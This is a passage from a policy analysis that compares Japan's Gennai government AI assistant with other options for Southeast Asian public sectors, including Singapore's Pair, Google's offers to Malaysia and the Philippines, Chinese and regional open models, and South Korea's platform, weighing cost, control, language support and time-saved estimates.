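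Gennai is also an awkward example of co-creation, because Japan designed it for its own officials before any Southeast Asian government was involved. That fits poorly with the contrast Yaita draws between Japan's "made-to-order" approach and the ready-made systems that American and Chinese companies sell. Other countries can adapt their own copies, but to make Gennai a joint project, Japan would have to let foreign developers contribute to the shared code and give their governments a say in what to build next.

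## What else can Southeast Asian governments choose?

Southeast Asian governments already have several alternatives to Gennai. Singapore built its own assistant for 150,000 public officers. Malaysia has free Google licences for up to 445,000, and the Philippines plans to give Google's tools to more than 200,000. Gennai's published code offers more control than an office subscription, but a ministry may not want to assemble its own system if it can get a finished product for free.

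### Singapore built its own

Singapore comes closest to having its own version of Gennai. Open Government Products, a government software team, launched an assistant called Pair in 2023. Officers use its chat for writing, analysis and coding. Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI* (2024) also lists companion tools, several of which resemble Gennai's applications. One repeats a task over thousands of inputs, another turns recordings into minutes in the official style, and a third searches parliamentary debates, laws and court judgments. Officers whose computers have no internet connection can use the AI by email.

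Officers may enter information graded up to "Restricted" and "Sensitive Normal", and the model suppliers do not log it. These grades do not exactly match Japan's level 2, but both governments let officials use AI on ordinary internal papers and prohibit it for the most secret ones.

Singapore and Japan also share a supplier, Anthropic. Pair's chat runs on Claude Sonnet 4, according to GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI*, and Singapore's government can change the model without rebuilding the product.

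In November 2025 the digital ministry, MDDI (2025), told parliament that about 80% of officers had tried Pair's chat. They had also used a second tool, AIBots, to make more than 20,000 chatbots for narrow jobs such as answering questions about procurement. By August 2026 almost 70% of officers regularly used AI tools of some kind, though agencies differed in how deeply they had adopted them (MDDI, 2026).

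Pair's costs are unusually public. Open Government Products' *Pair* (2026) reports 94,559 monthly users and third-quarter spending of $2.95 million, evidently for 2025 and presumably in Singapore dollars. That works out to $10.40 a month for each active user. Three-quarters of the spending went on infrastructure. Eight people worked on the product, five of them engineers.

Over a year, the same spending would come to about S$79 for each of the 150,000 officers, or 9,400 yen at an assumed rate of 120 yen to the Singapore dollar. The budget behind Gennai's trial is about 24,000 yen per official. This comparison overstates Pair's cost advantage, because Japan's budget also covers preparing millions of pages of documents and building new applications. Pair is also getting more expensive, as its monthly cost per user had risen by $3.01 in a single quarter.

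Singapore has a team of eight running an AI assistant for 95,000 people, which suggests that a capable government has little need for another country's code. But the team could rely on cloud services and security rules that Singapore had spent years building. GovInsider cautions that the approach is hard to copy because it also depended on one party's long hold on power and strong central control.

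Singapore is also preparing for AI agents. Its technology agency, GovTech, is testing a suite called AI Assistant Desk and planned to extend it to more officers later in 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) describes a registry that lists who owns each agent and what it does. The suite can stop an agent from deleting files or emailing outsiders. Malay Mail (2026) reports that these limits stay in place when GovTech replaces an outside AI tool. Japan's published rules leave more of these precautions to individual officials.

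Singapore's government uses technology from foreign companies. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked what would stop a foreign government from forcing a vendor to disclose citizens' data. MDDI (2026) replied that the government uses the best technology available, including from international vendors, under comprehensive safeguards.

### Malaysia has free licences and an order to build at home

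Malaysia started with AI in office software. Google Cloud's *445,000 Public Officers in Malaysia to Benefit from Generative AI* (2025) announced that up to 445,000 officers could use Gemini, Google's family of models, in their email, documents and spreadsheets. They can also ask questions about up to 250 sources at once and build small assistants for repeated tasks. The licences are free until 2028, according to Daily Express' *445,000 free AI licences for civil servants* (2025).

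Malaysia, like Japan, seems to have found it easier to open AI accounts than to teach people how to use them. More than 6,600 civil servants had trained to use AI in their daily work by 30 November 2026, according to The Star's *Over 6,600 civil servants trained in AI to boost public service efficiency* (2026). That equals about 1.5% of the number of licences, though many more may have taken the free online courses that the government made compulsory.

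Malaysia's policy shifted on 5 June 2026, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told his cabinet that government digital services must be developed internally. The Star's *Anwar directs all government digital services to be developed in-house* (2026) gives the reasons as data security and sovereignty, direct access to source code, and developing civil servants' skills. Technology companies objected that Malaysia could protect its data without sidelining an industry it had spent decades building, according to Dzulqarnain's *Digital sovereignty* (2026). It is unclear whether the order affects the Google licences, because they cover a bought product, not a service the government develops.

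Gennai's free code closely matches Anwar's reasons, because Malaysian engineers could read it, change it and learn from it. A version hosted in Tokyo or installed by a Japanese contractor would fit poorly with an order to work internally. The free code therefore suits Malaysia best, though it earns Japan the least.

Malaysia could build on its own government AI work. The National Digital Department's *JDN's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative* describes a public chatbot that the department's staff developed, guidelines for public bodies that use AI, and a test platform run with large cloud companies. The platform opened in August 2025 and had received 40 applications from 16 agencies by December. Malaysia also plans a "Sovereign AI Cloud", according to MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2026*.

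The proposed AI Governance Bill could add duties for anyone who adapts a foreign system. It would regulate both developers and deployers of AI, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). A ministry that rewrote part of Gennai for its own staff might count as both.

### The Philippines buys from Google, and others are undecided

In June 2026 the Philippine technology department and Google Cloud (2026) announced that more than 50,000 public servants would receive Gemini Enterprise, an application for finding, making and using AI agents. They plan to provide it, with Google's office software, to more than 200,000 within 18 months, which would be more people than in Japan's trial.

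Agencies order the tools through the government's online marketplace. In Google's examples, a building official asks for all pending permits in one district and gets them from several databases, and an economist uses agents to track fertiliser prices and draft a report. The product connects to Microsoft's office software as well as Google's. The department also plans agents that answer citizens' questions on topics such as disaster relief, by voice or text, in local languages. Neither side has published a price. The department says it will measure use, productivity, savings and satisfaction. Releasing the results would help other buyers.

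Most of the region is less far along. In *The Future of Governance*, Lee (2026) cites a comparison by the OECD and the Asian Development Bank that found 37.5% of Southeast Asian countries, evidently three out of eight, have a plan for AI in the public sector. Lee calls Indonesia and Thailand "early adopters" that should refine their strategies and release more useful data. Vietnam and the Philippines come next, and Lee advises them to invest in rules and data infrastructure. Brunei, Cambodia and Laos still need national AI plans and basic digital systems.

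These groups are a rough guide at best, since some of the figures date from 2023 and the Philippines has since signed one of the region's largest deals. Singapore has little use for Gennai, and a country without basic digital services has more urgent needs. The groups suggest that Indonesia or Thailand would be a better candidate, because both appear to have competent engineers and no large commitment yet.

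### American packages beyond office software

American AI laboratories also deal directly with states. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build domestic data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Groups of companies can propose packages that range from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans and diplomacy.

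Such a package includes the computing, which Gennai leaves the buyer to find, but it is far larger than a ministry needs for drafting letters. The government's control depends on the contract, and a data centre on national soil can still depend on foreign chips, updates and permission. A government that ran Gennai on Claude would face a similar risk of an American cut-off.

### Chinese models and SEA-LION

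Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models. As with Meta's Llama, a government can keep running its own copy whatever the maker does later. It pays for machines and engineers instead of a fee for each request. Alibaba also rents out computing from data centres in several Southeast Asian countries, which is easier for a government but leaves it less independent.

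Where a model runs matters more for secrecy than where it was made. A Chinese model on a ministry's own isolated computers need not send anything to China. Isolation doesn't change the model's answers, however, so a ministry in Manila or Hanoi should test what it writes about the South China Sea before using it for diplomatic briefings.

SEA-LION (South-East Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of open models from Singapore, trained on the region's languages. It had more than 200,000 downloads by June 2026, and companies across the region build applications with it, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model many times and never deploy it. SEA-LION's developers have built recent versions on open models from Google and Alibaba, so it is not wholly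 regional.

Gennai is a website and a set of applications that need a model, so a government could use it with SEA-LION or a Chinese model instead of choosing between them. The Digital Agency's published template for models that an organisation runs itself could be a starting point for connecting either. A Thai ministry could, for example, use SEA-LION for questions in Thai and Claude for long legal analyses. It would have to build and test the connections, but this combination might suit it better than any model on Gennai's Japanese list.

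### South Korea has a similar offer

South Korea is Japan's closest competitor. Its government has been building a shared AI platform for public bodies, and Thian's account in *GovMesh Digest* describes it at an early stage. Private cloud companies run their services in government-provided facilities, and agencies pay for what they use. Departments may use only South Korean models under the intelligence service's guidelines, whereas officials using Gennai choose mainly among American ones.

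South Korea's export plan is also more official than Japan's. Lee lists "K-Gov AX Model Global Expansion" among the 15 tasks for public services in the country's 2026 AI action plan ("AX" is short for AI transformation). The wording doesn't specify whether Seoul would supply software, advice or a whole platform, but the expansion is a stated government task, whereas the evidence for Japan's intention to offer Gennai is a press report about one minister.

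South Korea is also funding AI projects in the region. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Accelerates Support for ASEAN AI Computing Infrastructure* describes a five-year, $30 million project with digital academies in ten ASEAN countries and a computing centre in Indonesia that uses Korean AI chips. If that centre works well, Indonesian engineers will already know Korean equipment when their government chooses a system for its officials.

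A foreign government might still hesitate to copy South Korea's platform. A rule keeps foreign models out of South Korean ministries, so the platform uses only South Korean models. If another country copied it unchanged, its ministries would depend on those models.

### How the options compare

| Option | What a government gets | Who controls data and updates | Price | Government users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
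| Gennai's published code | Website and a few applications, but no models | The government that runs it | Code is free; cloud, models and staff are not | None known outside Japan |
| Home-built system, such as Pair | Tools made for local work | The government, apart from the model | About S$10 a month per active user | 94,559 a month in Singapore |
| Google's office and agent tools | Finished software and training | Google updates it; agencies set permissions | Free in Malaysia until 2028; not public in the Philippines | Up to 445,000 eligible in Malaysia; 50,000 planned at first in the Philippines |
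| American export package | Computing, models and applications | Depends on the contract | Negotiated | No public count |
| Chinese open-weight model | A model only | Whoever runs the copy | Usually free to download; computing is not | No public count |
| South Korean platform | Korean models on private clouds | The Korean state and companies | Fees based on use | South Korean agencies |
| SEA-LION | A model only | Whoever runs the copy | Free to download; computing is not | Mainly companies, not ministries |

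**Price.** "Free" means different things in this table. Google's offer to Malaysia includes the model, the servers and some training, while with Gennai's code Malaysia would pay for all three. Model fees for 445,000 officials would be about $17.6 million a year at the prices and ten requests a day assumed earlier for a Thai ministry. The real bill would probably be much lower, since many officials would seldom use the system, but Google's offer is still valuable.

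Google presumably expects to earn it back. Once officials keep their files, notes and custom assistants in its products, leaving in 2028 will be expensive, and Malaysia will have less bargaining power. Google agreed to charge US federal agencies $0.47 each for its government AI tools through 2026, according to the procurement agency GSA (2025). That price is not open to other governments, and it is little guide to what anyone will pay afterwards.

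**Languages.** Gennai compares poorly because it has no ready-made translator for any Southeast Asian language. SEA-LION's developers trained it for the region, and Google has promised local-language services in the Philippines. Gennai's disadvantage matters less for Indonesian or Vietnamese than for languages with little written material, because general models now handle the larger languages fairly well.

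Singapore is the only country in the comparison with its own mature set of administrative applications for local officials. Google supplies general tools that agencies can adapt, and Gennai's specialised applications mostly serve Japanese procedures. Applications built elsewhere will need source documents, which can be hard to get. ASEAN governments leave 64.7% of their data on public services unpublished, according to World Bank figures reported in The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. A ministry's staff can access internal files that an outside supplier cannot, which favours building the applications in-house, with or without Gennai.

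**Support.** Google promises training and workshops, and a dissatisfied ministry can contact the company. The Digital Agency has no help desk for foreign users and does not accept code contributions from them.

### Whose evidence is best?

Several of these tools come with an estimate of time saved. The table converts the estimates to hours per user per week.

| Tool | Hours saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
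| Gennai, 2026 | 1.83 | Weekly users' own estimates |
| Google's pilot in Malaysia | 3.25 | Feedback and usage data from 270 officers, reported by Google |
| Pair | About 3.7 | Its developers' estimate of time saved per task |
| AI tools in Malaysian ministries, 2025 | About 12.5 | Survey of more than 16,500 officers |

These four estimates are not a sound basis for ranking the tools, because none comes from a published comparison of officials who had the tool with officials who did not. The last figure comes from a World Bank survey in which Malaysian officers reported saving 2.5 hours a day, nearly a third of their working time. If officers across 28 ministries had really saved that much time, the public would probably have noticed. Pair's figure is based on an assumed saving of 75 minutes on an average task, which is possible for a long report but not for a short email.

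Japan's estimate of the time saved is the lowest of the four, and the Digital Agency deserves some credit for publishing it along with the number of people who never use Gennai and their complaints about accuracy. A cautious buyer should trust these findings more than a vendor's account of a successful pilot. But they give no reason to think that Gennai saves more time than its rivals.

### The case for Gennai

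Gennai makes most sense for a government that wants to own its system but has not built one. It could spend a year writing user management, permissions and a way to add applications, or start with code that dozens of Japanese public bodies already use. Once Japan releases the management software in version 2.0, one national agency could use it to serve every ministry.

A government using Gennai could also change models as prices and politics changed, whereas an office subscription ties the model to the software around it. It could run a Chinese or regional model within the country for internal papers and use an American one for harder work. Skills written in plain text would be easier to move than assistants that exist only inside one company's product. Even a government that stayed with Google could use a working copy of Gennai to bargain when its free licences ran out.

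Japan's experience of using Gennai in a large bureaucracy also has some value. Its officials know where a ministry's secrecy rules get in the way, what staff ask for, and why some never log in. Google knows its own product better, but it hasn't had to work under government procedures such as clearing a minister's answer with other departments.

### The case against

Much of what makes Gennai distinctive would not carry over to other countries. Its best specialised applications follow Japanese law and procedure, and its chat relies on American models that other governments can buy directly. No government outside Japan is known to use Gennai, so the first to adopt it would run into problems before others did, and no supplier would be obliged to fix them.

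Lee's lessons from South Korea also count against Gennai. Lee advises governments to move beyond building everything themselves and to add AI to the tools that officials already use, such as Excel, instead of introducing separate systems. Gennai is a separate website. In Malaysia and the Philippines, Gemini appears inside the email and documents that many officials have open all day, and busy people will often use a tool that is already open even if it is slightly worse.

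Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has made an argument close to the Japanese cabinet's definition of sovereignty. At a conference in Jakarta in June 2026, she said that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of AI and should concentrate on governing it well and choosing their own partners. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and Teo promised more investment in shared language models, governance toolkits and training for the region. She did not mention sharing Pair, but if Singapore did, its neighbours could get an assistant from a government that already works with them in English and has experience with the region's languages.
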